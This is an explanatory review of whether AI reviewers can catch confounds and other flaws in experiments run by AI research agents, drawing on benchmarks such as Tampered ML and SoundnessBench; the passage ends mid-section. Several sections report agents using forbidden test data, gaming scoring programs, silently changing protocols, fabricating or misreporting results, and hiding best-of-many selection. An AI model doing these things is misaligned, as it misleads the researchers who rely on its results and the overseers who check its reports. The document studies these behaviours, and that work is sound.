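# Can AI reviewers catch confounds in experiments run by AI agents?

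## What is a confound, and what does an AI reviewer of an experiment do?

A research agent is a language model with tools that designs and runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. Most of this work is in machine learning, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory. Often a language model also checks the results. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or in a larger system, that looks for faults in a study. Some faults are easy to spot, such as a program that crashes or an accuracy above 100%. Methodological flaws are harder to spot, because the evidence can fail to support the conclusion even when the code runs, the arithmetic is right and the paper reads well.

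A confound is a factor that changes along with the one being tested, so the experimenter can't tell how much each contributed to the result. For example, if a team trains a bigger model on newer data and gets a better score, it can't tell whether the size or the data caused the improvement. The remedy is a control, a comparison that holds the suspected confound fixed. Here, the team would also train the bigger model on the old data.

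### A two-point gain over the baseline

Suppose an agent invents a new method for training image classifiers and compares it with a baseline, an established method that the new one is meant to improve on. On the test set, which contains images that neither model saw in training, the new method gets 74.0% right and the baseline gets 72.0%. The agent reports a gain of two percentage points.

Both methods have a learning rate, a number that sets how much the model changes at each training step. The model barely learns if the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable if it is too high. The best rate differs from method to method. The agent tried 20 rates for the new method and kept the best, but used only one for the baseline.

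| | One learning rate | Best of 20 learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | not run |
| New method | not reported | 74.0% |

The two scores are in diagonally opposite cells of this table, so they differ in both the method and the amount of tuning. The method may account for the full two-point difference, or for none of it if a better learning rate would have raised the baseline just as much.

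Luck can add to the gap. Scores differ between runs even under identical settings because training involves random choices. Suppose the new method is no better than the baseline, the learning rate has no effect, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 runs is on average about 1.87 points above the mean, so the agent would report a gain of nearly two points from luck alone. This happens only if the agent picks the winner by the same scores that it reports. Picking the winner on a validation set (separate images reserved for such choices) and then testing only that winner removes most of the effect of luck, but not the effect of unequal tuning.

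The missing control, the empty cell at the top right, would show how much of the gain comes from tuning. The agent should tune the baseline over 20 learning rates as well, use the validation set to choose the best rate for the baseline and for the method, and test each choice in several new runs. If the baseline now reaches 74%, tuning explains the gain. If it stays at 72%, the method explains the full two points, and if it reaches 73%, the method explains about one.

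Running both methods at one shared learning rate can be unfair, because a value that suits one can make the other perform badly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Lion and AdamW are similar optimizers, but Lion works best with a setting called weight decay at about 0.6, and AdamW at about 0.1. A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same tuning effort. *PyHopper* (2022), the paper on a tuning tool of that name, offers several ways to do this: the same running time for each method, the same number of tuning steps, or the same list of candidate settings.

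The example resembles real cases. AdamW is the usual baseline for new optimizers, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning its learning rate alone, in a recipe that several earlier papers had used, could make training up to twice as fast. Several new optimizers had claimed a speed-up of about that size. A baseline can be poorly tuned without anyone cheating. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes that researchers have total control over their baselines, and can easily pick a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method without knowing how well it suits the old one. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described improvements that were credited to new network architectures but really came from better tuning. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) described a similar problem in image classification with small datasets, where tuned new methods were compared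 with baselines at default settings.

### Ablations, leakage and selection

An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. If the agent's method combines a new way of cropping images with a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), one ablation drops the cropping and keeps the loss function. Leaving out a needed ablation is a flaw, and *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) treats an ablation as missing when a paper should have reported it but did not. An ablation can also be confounded. If the agent trains the trimmed version at the learning rate it chose for the full method, the trimmed version may do badly because that rate doesn't suit it, rather than because the removed part matters.

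Data leakage occurs when training or model selection uses information that should have been kept for the final test. The simplest example is a photograph that appears in both the training set and the test set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes eight types, some much less obvious. For example, a researcher may fill in missing values with averages from the whole dataset before splitting it, or may train a model to predict high blood pressure using data on which patients take drugs for it.

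P-hacking is trying several analyses or runs and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. The name refers to the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define p-hacking as any measure that a researcher applies to make a non-significant p-value significant. One test of a useless method gives a false positive 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one false positive in *k* independent tests is 1 − 0.95^*k*. So an agent that compares two equally good models on ten independent datasets, and reports only a dataset where p fell below 0.05, has a 40% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. This chance is the same whether or not the agent means to mislead, and Stefan and Schönbrodt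 note that people who p-hack often find their own reasons for each choice convincing.

Machine-learning papers often compare scores without any p-value, so the same habit takes the form of post-hoc selection, choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores. An agent does this when it trains five variants, checks the test accuracy of each and writes its paper about the best one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) liken this to training on the test data.

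These labels overlap. If the agent in the tuning example had picked its learning rate by test accuracy, the experiment would have had leakage and post-hoc selection as well as the confound. Researchers also define the labels differently. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models judge experiment designs, lists "confounded comparison" and "unfair comparison" separately. It puts extra tuning for one method under "unfair comparison", though by the definition above it is a confound.

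### From idea to write-up

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of a research agent, The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. The system proposes ideas within a field the user names and discards those too close to published work. Its more independent version then experiments in four stages: it gets a basic version of the code running, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments and runs ablations. Within each stage it writes and runs many variants of the code, and a language model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. The system then writes a paper from its notes and plots. An automated reviewer reads the PDF and returns scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict to accept or reject.

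Separate stages for tuning and ablations do not rule out the flaws described above. A search that keeps the best variant at every step can give the favoured method many attempts, and the final comparison is fair only if the baseline got a similar chance to improve.

A reviewer can check the design, the finished paper, or the code and logs. If the design plans to try 20 learning rates for one method and only one for the other, the agent can correct this before using any computing time. But the reviewer cannot know whether the agent will follow the plan, and the plan may not mention tuning. Human peer reviewers usually get the finished paper, which contains only what the agent chose to write. The agent might report the final learning rate for each method but leave out how many it tried.

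With the code and logs, a reviewer can count the runs and find 20 for the new method and one for the baseline. Code, logs and intermediate results make up the research trace, the record of what an agent did. The AI Scientist, for example, saves each variant's script, plan, scores and any error messages. Reading all this takes a lot of work, since the 800 agent runs that Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* average 92 steps each. The count of learning rates is also only as accurate as the logs.

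Review can start before a run ends. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the research agent can request comments from a critic while it works, and it also receives a report from a separate reviewer. Such a reviewer can be the same model as the agent, a different model or a person. A model from the agent's own family may make the same errors as the agent.

### Three kinds of flaw

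How much the logs help a reviewer depends on the flaw. For example, the agent could write three versions of its paper on the new training method, all based on the same confounded experiment.

In one version, the agent states openly that it tried 20 learning rates for its method and one for the baseline. The report is accurate, but the design cannot support the claim. The reviewer has all the evidence and must work out whether unequal tuning would produce this gain by itself. Fei and colleagues' catalogue of agent failures includes a less subtle form of the same flaw, an experiment that does not test its intended hypothesis.

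If the agent instead writes that it tuned both methods equally, the report misstates what it did. The design it describes is sound, so even an excellent reviewer who has only the paper will probably pass it, unless some other detail contradicts the claim. Catching this flaw takes less methodological insight than in the previous case, but the reviewer must be able to compare the text with the code and logs. Fei and colleagues list several flaws of this kind, including claims that no run supports and code that departs from the method in the paper. They also note that many failures leave no trace in the report.

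In the last version the agent does not mention tuning, so the reviewer has to notice an omission, which requires an idea of what a careful study would contain. The agent may have never done the missing work, or done it without reporting it. A knowledgeable reader of the paper can ask for work that was never done, such as the control with the tuned baseline or a skipped ablation. But the agent did run the new method 19 other times, which a reader of the paper can at most suspect and a reader of the logs can look up. Concealed negative results are also unreported work, while a missing baseline is usually one the agent never ran.

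### Recall, false alarms, precision and F1

To test a reviewer, researchers need studies with known flaws. They can collect documented real errors or use planted flaws, which are errors added to a study on purpose. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 studies, 20 of which have a flaw.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed study | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound study | 16 | 64 | 80 |
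| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real or planted flaws that the reviewer finds, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags as flawed, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are correct, here 14 of 30, or 47%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Here it is 0.56.

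Precision and F1 depend on how common flaws are among the studies reviewed. If the same reviewer checks 50 flawed and 50 sound studies, with its recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, it will flag 35 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones. Precision rises to 78% and F1 to 0.74, though the reviewer has not improved. On the same 100 studies, a useless reviewer that flags every study gets an F1 of 0.67. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of flawed studies and the F1 that flagging every study would get.

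Many AI reviewers write a list of criticisms instead of a yes or no. Researchers can calculate precision and recall by counting criticisms, but they can't calculate a false-alarm rate, because its denominator includes the criticisms that a reviewer rightly did not make, and nobody can count those. Precision also depends on the answer key. Abramovich and Chechik count a missing ablation that a model proposes as correct if it matches one that a human reviewer of the same paper asked for. A sensible proposal that no human reviewer made counts as an error, so such a test can understate the model's precision.

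## What goes wrong in experiments that AI agents run?

How much a reviewer can help depends on which flaws the experiments contain. Luo and colleagues ran the most controlled tests for such flaws, on two research agents. The AI Scientist v2 is the more independent version of the system described above, and Agent Laboratory is a tool for assisting human researchers that can also work alone.

### Four tests on an invented task

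An agent may do well on a public dataset because its language model memorised the answers in training. Luo and colleagues ruled this out by inventing a task. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". The rule consists of conditions that must all hold, such as the row having exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares. The agent gets labelled rows and has to develop a method that predicts the labels of new ones.

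The researchers tested whether the agents choose easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods) by asking them to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The datasets had random names and came in random order, so the only clue to difficulty was the best earlier score listed beside each one. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see these scores and 18% when it could not, compared with 20% for an even spread. Agent Laboratory preferred neither easy nor hard datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, and hiding the scores barely changed this. This is careless, but it doesn't favour the agent's own method because the list was in random order.

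To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should get only about 80% or 70% right. A score above this ceiling would suggest that the agent had used the test labels. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each did 20 runs. The researchers found no peeking at the test data by either system, but a poor method could gain from test labels and still stay under the ceiling. Six of the 40 runs scored above the ceiling, three of them at 100%, because the agent had used only part of the dataset or had made up a new one. In another run, Agent Laboratory used made-up data and scored 66%, below the ceiling. Its papers never disclosed the use of partial or made-up data, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left this out too.

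To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues let the agents report either or both of two equally valid scores. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers could make either score the lower one by flipping labels among the rows with the most shapes or the most colours. An agent gaming the metric would report only the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice instead depended mostly on which score the task description listed first. When the shape score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower. When the colour score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, and in 16 it reported only other metrics, such as F1 or the training loss. The researchers found no sign of deliberate misuse in either system.

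Post-hoc selection was the clearest failure. Both systems produce several candidate experiments, and a language model then chooses which one to develop or report. The researchers assembled 20 sets of five candidates. In each set, one candidate was best in training, validation and testing. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. If the selection ignored test scores, the choices would stay the same. Each percentage below is based on 200 choices.

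| Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Whatever the motive for these choices, the winner's reported test score will be too high on average, like the best of 20 runs in the earlier example. This is true even though some of the choices could be defended, because a candidate that does well in validation and badly in testing looks suspicious.

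### What newer agents do

Both systems date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so these percentages are out of date, but the flaws persist. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs of newer general-purpose agents, with models such as Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Some of the tasks came from MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The test files were in a folder that the agents could open but were told not to use for developing their methods. In 88% of the MLE-Bench runs, an automated detector found that the agent had exploited the test cases or gamed the scoring program.

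The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues' negative one. Luo and colleagues looked for scores that were too high, while Siow and colleagues looked for the behaviour in the logs, whether or not it raised the score. Leakage has also turned up outside such tests. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoveryAgent* that their own agent downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to.

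Siow and colleagues' detector found at least one violation of research integrity in 299 of the 300 runs. This is their least informative number, because many of the detector's flags may be false. It raised 13.2 flags per run on average, and about 13% of its flags were wrong on 60 other runs that experts had labelled. At that rate, an average run would collect one or two false flags. The types of violation are more useful. About 58% of the flags were for misreported work or inflated contributions, so the most common problem was how the agents described their experiments.

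*Into the Unknown* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In this benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and an AI judge checked the integrity of the results. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four, while the other six agents had none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and could have favoured its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many as the original judge but ranked the developers in the same order. The gap between agents may therefore be real, but the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

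Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Human reviewers found outright invention when they checked papers by *FARS* (2026), an automated research system, against its code and logs. They flagged 16 mentions of fabricated results and 20 of invented methods or baselines as integrity violations.

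*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a mismatch between the agent's paper and the underlying files in 77% of cases for Kimi Code, 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex.

An agent's checks on its own work don't always help. In one run described in *Into the Unknown*, the agent's checking program reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, though the agent had never scheduled four of the experiments in its plan. The program didn't compare its list with the plan, and the agent kept relying on the program in later reviews.

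### Code that runs but breaks the plan

The undisclosed dataset changes that Luo and colleagues came across belong to a wider group of flaws that Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call "methodological hallucinations" in *Beyond Execution*. These are silent violations of the planned experimental constraints in code that still runs cleanly. They studied 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published work in 12 areas of machine learning. Each attempt had a written specification of the required components, data, baselines and metrics. They found at least one of the following problems in 17 of the 30 attempts (57%), and many attempts had several.

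| Problem | Example | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but claiming a full test | Testing one of three required configurations | 16 |
| Changing the protocol silently | Training a model from scratch because the pretrained version failed to download | 6 |
| Dropping the core method | Replacing a text generator with a lookup of exact matches | 5 |
| Running at too small a scale | A simple model beats the published method, but only because the experiment is small | 4 |
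| Saving results under the wrong names | Correct scores that the checking program can't find | 2 |

The failed download shows how an agent can create a confound without planning to. The original researchers had pretrained the model, PEGASUS. If the agent's copy, trained from scratch, loses to a baseline, the cause may be the missing pretraining rather than the method. The lookup is worse, because its score doesn't measure the method the experiment was meant to test. Yet both programs finish without an error and produce plausible numbers.

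Many of these problems start with a shortage of computing power. An agent that runs out of memory or time can stop early or continue with less data or training. Either choice may be sensible if the agent reports it. The problem is when it doesn't, because a reduced experiment can even reverse the original conclusion, as in the small-scale runs.

The 57% figure includes saving a correct score under the wrong name, a formatting error that doesn't affect the science. Of the 17 affected attempts, 16 stopped early. The rate of silent changes to the protocol was 20%. These figures depend on Yu and colleagues' own auditing system, since an attempt counted as clean only if it passed all three of the system's checks.

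### Evidence that doesn't change the conclusion

An agent can also run the right experiment and then ignore the result. Queen and colleagues cite two studies of research traces for this and related problems: selective use of evidence, conclusions that the experiments don't support, and failure to revise beliefs. The studies are the paper by Luo and colleagues and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, who ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent has to identify unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching what happens.

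The researchers turned each trace in a sample of these runs into a diagram of the agent's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and marked how they were connected. Its labels agreed with human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on 25 traces. In 68% of the sampled traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never designed an experiment to test. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and in 71% it never updated a belief.

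Not all of this is bad reasoning, since an agent whose first guess fits the data has nothing to revise. Unused results were also most common (82%) in tasks with a well-defined procedure, where ignoring a result may do little harm. But the rate was still 60% in tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best current models.

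*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) suggests that agents can give answers their data don't support. It tested agents on biological datasets that had been edited to remove or reverse the evidence for the correct answer. With the evidence removed, Claude agents still gave the original answer often enough to earn 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often noticed that the evidence was gone but kept the answer. When the evidence was reversed, most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but these runs gave no sign of having done so. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells, changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

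### Mistakes, rewards and unknown rates

Some of these flaws look like honest mistakes, because the agent gained nothing from them. Examples include Agent Laboratory's habit of taking the first datasets on the list and the saving of correct scores under the wrong names. Many of the misplaced numbers may also be honest mistakes, if they are too low about as often as they are too high.

Post-hoc selection in Luo and colleagues' two systems has a different cause. Only the test scores changed between the two conditions, and the choices changed with them, so the cause is a selection rule that uses test scores. This error inflates results, and more computing power makes it worse by giving the agent more candidates to choose from. It should also be easier to fix, since a developer can hide the test scores until the choice is final. Luo and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the same feedback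 encourages agents to swap in small or made-up datasets, which are quick to run and can give high scores.

Pressure to finish the task may have a similar effect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests agents in situations where they may be tempted to fabricate or misrepresent results to complete the task. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that 34.2% of the benchmark's 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output.

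Other cases are hard to call mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Nobody knows how common these problems are in the agent-run experiments that people rely on. The published rates range from nearly every run, in Siow and colleagues' study, to 28 of 96 code repositories, in *Beyond the Text* (2026). *Beyond the Text* looked for claims that the agents' own files did not support, and it also found data leakage in seven of the 96 repositories. The studies used different agents and tasks and counted different things, and some included deliberate traps. None of the rates above is specifically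 for confounds, and Luo and colleagues' four tests did not cover unequal tuning.

Better reporting would help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 67% disclosed the number of attempts and how they were selected. For the remaining third, a reader can't tell how much a good result depends on selection.

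## Can a model tell a sound experiment design from a confounded one?

A reviewer that checks an experiment before it runs must judge from the design alone whether the planned comparison can support the conclusion. The most direct test of this skill is Tampered ML, which Ebadian and colleagues published in October 2026. A model reads two versions of an experiment design, one with a planted flaw, and chooses the more methodologically sound version. The benchmark has 1,858 such pairs.

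Answers are easy to mark because the two designs in a pair differ in only one place. Two designs by different researchers would differ in many ways, and experts could disagree about which is better overall. Pairing also means the reviewer only has to judge what the change does to the experiment, whereas in benchmarks that plant errors in whole papers it has to find the flaw first.

### Building the pairs

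The designs come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026. Language models do most of the construction. Claude Opus 4.6 lists the facts of one experiment, such as its data, tuning, metrics and controls, and marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified. The pipeline turns this list into a prose proposal. Opus 4.6 then plans a flaw in one design choice and edits the proposal to include it. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes about 20 of them (2%).

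Each pair has to pass several checks, which Claude models carry out:

- The original matches the paper and makes sense on its own.
- The edited detail differs from what the paper did, including in its other variants and ablations.
- The edit changes what an experimenter would do, so no single program could follow both versions.
- A reader can detect the flaw without seeing the paper.
- Nothing in the wording gives away which version is the edited one.

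A candidate that failed a check got one more attempt before the pipeline discarded it. Ebadian and colleagues then removed the pairs that a group of models could already solve.

The paper describes one pair that human validators used for practice. Design A is the original, and Design B tunes its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) directly on the test set, so its reported accuracy will be too high. The pair also contains a decoy, a phrase about following established best practices, which sounds rigorous but doesn't change the experiment.

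That flaw is data leakage, which accounts for only 2.8% of the benchmark. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5%, or about 380 pairs. In an invented example, the original design might train a new image classifier and an older one from scratch, while the tampered version starts the new one from a pretrained model, with the justification "as is standard for this architecture". Any gain could then come from the pretraining. Other categories include experiments that measure the wrong thing for their claim and experiments that remove the conditions where the tested mechanism would help. The benchmark counts unequal tuning separately, so the share of confounds in the broader sense is higher than 20.5%.

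### Scores in both orders

A model may favour whichever design it reads first, so Ebadian and colleagues show it each pair twice, once with the original first and once with the original second. Per-order accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs answered correctly both times. Random guessing scores 50% on per-order accuracy and 25% on both-orders accuracy. A model that always picks the first design scores 50% and 0%, respectively.

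Claude Opus 5 answered 77.9% of the pairs correctly in both orders. Claude Fable 5 was about as good, but it declined to answer 7.8% of them. It solved 79.6% of the pairs it answered, or 73.5% of all pairs if refusals count as errors. With each order counted separately, both models scored between 86% and 88%. Ebadian and colleagues give no reason for Fable 5's refusals. The refusals may have little to do with the model's judgment, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safety filters stop some prompts before they reach Fable 5.

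The gap between the two measures shows how often a model contradicts itself. Per-order accuracy equals both-orders accuracy plus half the share of pairs that the model gets right in only one order. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of the largest gaps, the answers break down like this:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 43% | 25% |
| Right in one order only | 47% | 50% |
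| Wrong in both orders | 10% | 25% |

When the order of the two designs was swapped, Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on almost half of the pairs, close to the rate expected from random choice. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on about 14% of pairs. Asking twice, once in each order, is therefore a useful precaution that adds only one query per pair. When Opus 4.6 chose the same design both times, it was right about four times out of five.

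The paper shows separate results for confounded comparisons only in a chart, without printing the numbers. Stronger models beat weaker ones in every category of flaw, but the ranking among the strongest is less clear.

### Why the order matters

When a model is right in only one of the two orders, it is usually the one with the original first, so the model tends to favour whichever design it reads first. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed version first distorts how the model judges the original.

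Language models don't all lean this way. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an order bias in 908 answers. It picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of these cases and the first in only one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that frontier and reasoning models had less order bias than small ones, but still had some. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is greatest when the options are close in quality. This may be why it is so large in Tampered ML, where the two designs share about 98% of their wording.

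Ebadian and colleagues also checked whether the correct half of these split verdicts was luck. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reasoning behind each correct answer and a description of the planted flaw, and had it judge whether the reasoning identified that flaw. In 85.5% of 8,781 cases from 19 models, the reasoning named the right detail and the right problem with it. For Opus 4.6 the share was 92%. GPT-5.2 agreed with Opus 4.7 on 149 of the 160 cases it rechecked.

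The researchers conclude that these answers were mostly not flukes, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The designs differ in only one place, so a model that favoured the first design for no good reason would still find that difference when it produced an argument against the second. Naming the correct problem does take some methodological knowledge, which the models evidently have but don't apply consistently.

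Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, the Opus models and GPT-5.5 tended to reason for longer, and were often less confident, when the original came second. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, so a user can't use its confidence to decide which verdicts to check.

### Noticing a flaw and giving it enough weight

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning in cases where they chose the tampered design, and found seven recurring failures.

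| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Relies on a memory of the source paper, which may be wrong |
| Convention as validity | Treats common practice as proof that a choice is sound |
| Echoing plausible rationales | Repeats the tampered design's own justification |
| Specificity as rigour | Takes added detail or disclosure as a sign of correctness |
| Failure to weight decisive flaws | Criticises both designs without seeing which fault matters most |
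| Self-contradiction | Condemns a choice in one order and defends it in the other |
| Misapplied principles | Applies a real methodological rule in the wrong place or direction |

In one case, the tampered design leaked some of the answers through its image captions. The model noticed the leak but still preferred this design because the leak was disclosed, while the original design left its procedure unspecified. In another case, the tampered design left failures out of a win-rate calculation. The model called this exclusion a red flag when the original design was shown first, but praised it for isolating the effect of interest when the original was shown second.

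The preference for detail may come partly from how the benchmark was made. A faithful original keeps the gaps in its source paper, while a planted edit often adds a specific instruction. But the weakness would also matter in real reviews, because a research agent can easily fill a proposal with procedural detail.

In many of these cases the model identified the confound and then excused it. A reviewer that overlooks a confound needs closer reading or more knowledge, but here the model already had the information it needed and misjudged how much the confound mattered. A person who reads the comments may still spot the decisive one, but an automated pipeline that acts only on the verdict will run the flawed experiment.

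### Hints and longer reasoning

If models have trouble weighing the flaw, directing their attention to it should help. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 harder pairs that Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 had gotten wrong. Opus 4.7 and Gemini did better when they were told that one design had a deliberate flaw and asked which one. Also telling them the category of the flaw produced the largest further gain.

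Another prompt supplied critiques of each design from three independent reviewers, sorted by severity, without revealing the tampering. It then asked for the sounder design as before. This also raised accuracy, especially for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did best with all the help combined, while additional help did not improve Gemini's accuracy once the prompt named the category.

Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean. The researchers chose these pairs because a model had failed on them, mostly in a single trial, and it would probably have gotten some of them right on a second trial without any help.

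In a real review, nobody knows in advance that a flaw exists, let alone its category. A reviewer could check the categories one by one, but it would then be prompted eight times to find a flaw, even in a sound design. Tampered ML can't show how many false alarms this would cause, because one design in every pair is flawed. The separate critiques are the most practical of these aids because they require no advance knowledge of the flaw.

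Longer reasoning helped every model with an adjustable reasoning setting, but with diminishing returns. It did not make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the other models at their best.

### Judging one design alone

Reviewers rarely have a clean copy of the design for comparison. To test how much having one helps, Ebadian and colleagues took 1,000 of the pairs and had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. They averaged three scores per design and counted a pair as correct if the original scored higher, with half credit for a tie. Random guessing would again score 50%.

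When scoring each design separately, every model did worse than it had when comparing the same pairs directly, with each order counted separately. The drops ranged from 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 still came first with 68.8%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67.6%. Opus 4.6 dropped the least, probably because separate scoring removed the order effect that had hurt its results. Giving the models a custom rubric for each item did not eliminate the drop.

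Even 68.8% overstates how well a reviewer would do with only one design to judge. On this scale, any score from 70 to 89 means that the design is sound. If the original gets 86 and the flawed version 84, the pair counts as correct, but a reviewer with a pass mark of 70 would approve both. The order of the scale can also affect which designs pass. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some models favour the scores listed first in a rubric and others favour those listed last. The scale in Tampered ML always starts with "excellent". If a model favoured the first position, both scores in a pair would rise and the comparison would stay the same, but more of the flawed designs would pass.

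*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can correctly approve or reject an experiment design. It extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from 1,099 ICLR submissions and had 12 models rate each plan's soundness as high or low. The answer key came from the conference reviewers' soundness scores, with middling submissions left out. One prompt was neutral, and a stricter one told the models to answer "low" unless the design was clearly strong. The table counts the 458 designs that reviewers scored low as flawed and the 641 they scored high as sound.

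| | Recall, neutral prompt | False alarms, neutral prompt | Recall, strict prompt | False alarms, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 26.0% | 8.2% | 80.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 25.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 2.8% | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 3.9% | 89.1% | 64.1% |

With the neutral prompt, the models approved 74% of the weak designs on average. The strict prompt mostly made them reject more designs, both weak and strong. The gap between recall and false alarms, which roughly measures how well a reviewer separates weak designs from strong ones, was 18 points with the neutral prompt and 16 with the strict one. The effect varied widely by model. With the strict prompt, Opus 4.6's gap grew from 25 to 39 points, while GPT-5.4 rejected every design and had a gap of zero.

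The conference reviewers had seen the results, which could have influenced their scores. So Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. With the neutral prompt, the models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. The flaws occurred naturally, so they are more realistic than planted ones, but Ho and colleagues don't report how many were confounds.

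The models catch gross errors. When Ho and colleagues took 100 strong designs and replaced their datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models fail on subtler problems, sometimes because they underrate a gap they have noticed. One plan proposed training a speech model on sound and video and then running it on sound alone, partly to save computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan listed no measure of efficiency and did not mention whether the hyperparameter selection was fair, but still rated it highly because the plan used standard datasets, baselines and metrics. Claude Opus 4.6 also noticed the missing efficiency measure, but suggested that the plan might cover it implicitly. The conference reviewers had objected mainly to unfair comparisons and missing ablations.

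### How reliable is Tampered ML?

Language models both planted and checked the flaws in Tampered ML, so some of them may not be real. Ebadian and colleagues recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to check 210 pairs of original and tampered designs, with one person per pair. Each person first chose the better design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential.

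They accepted 166 of the 210 pairs, or 79%. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed, and these were less often valid:

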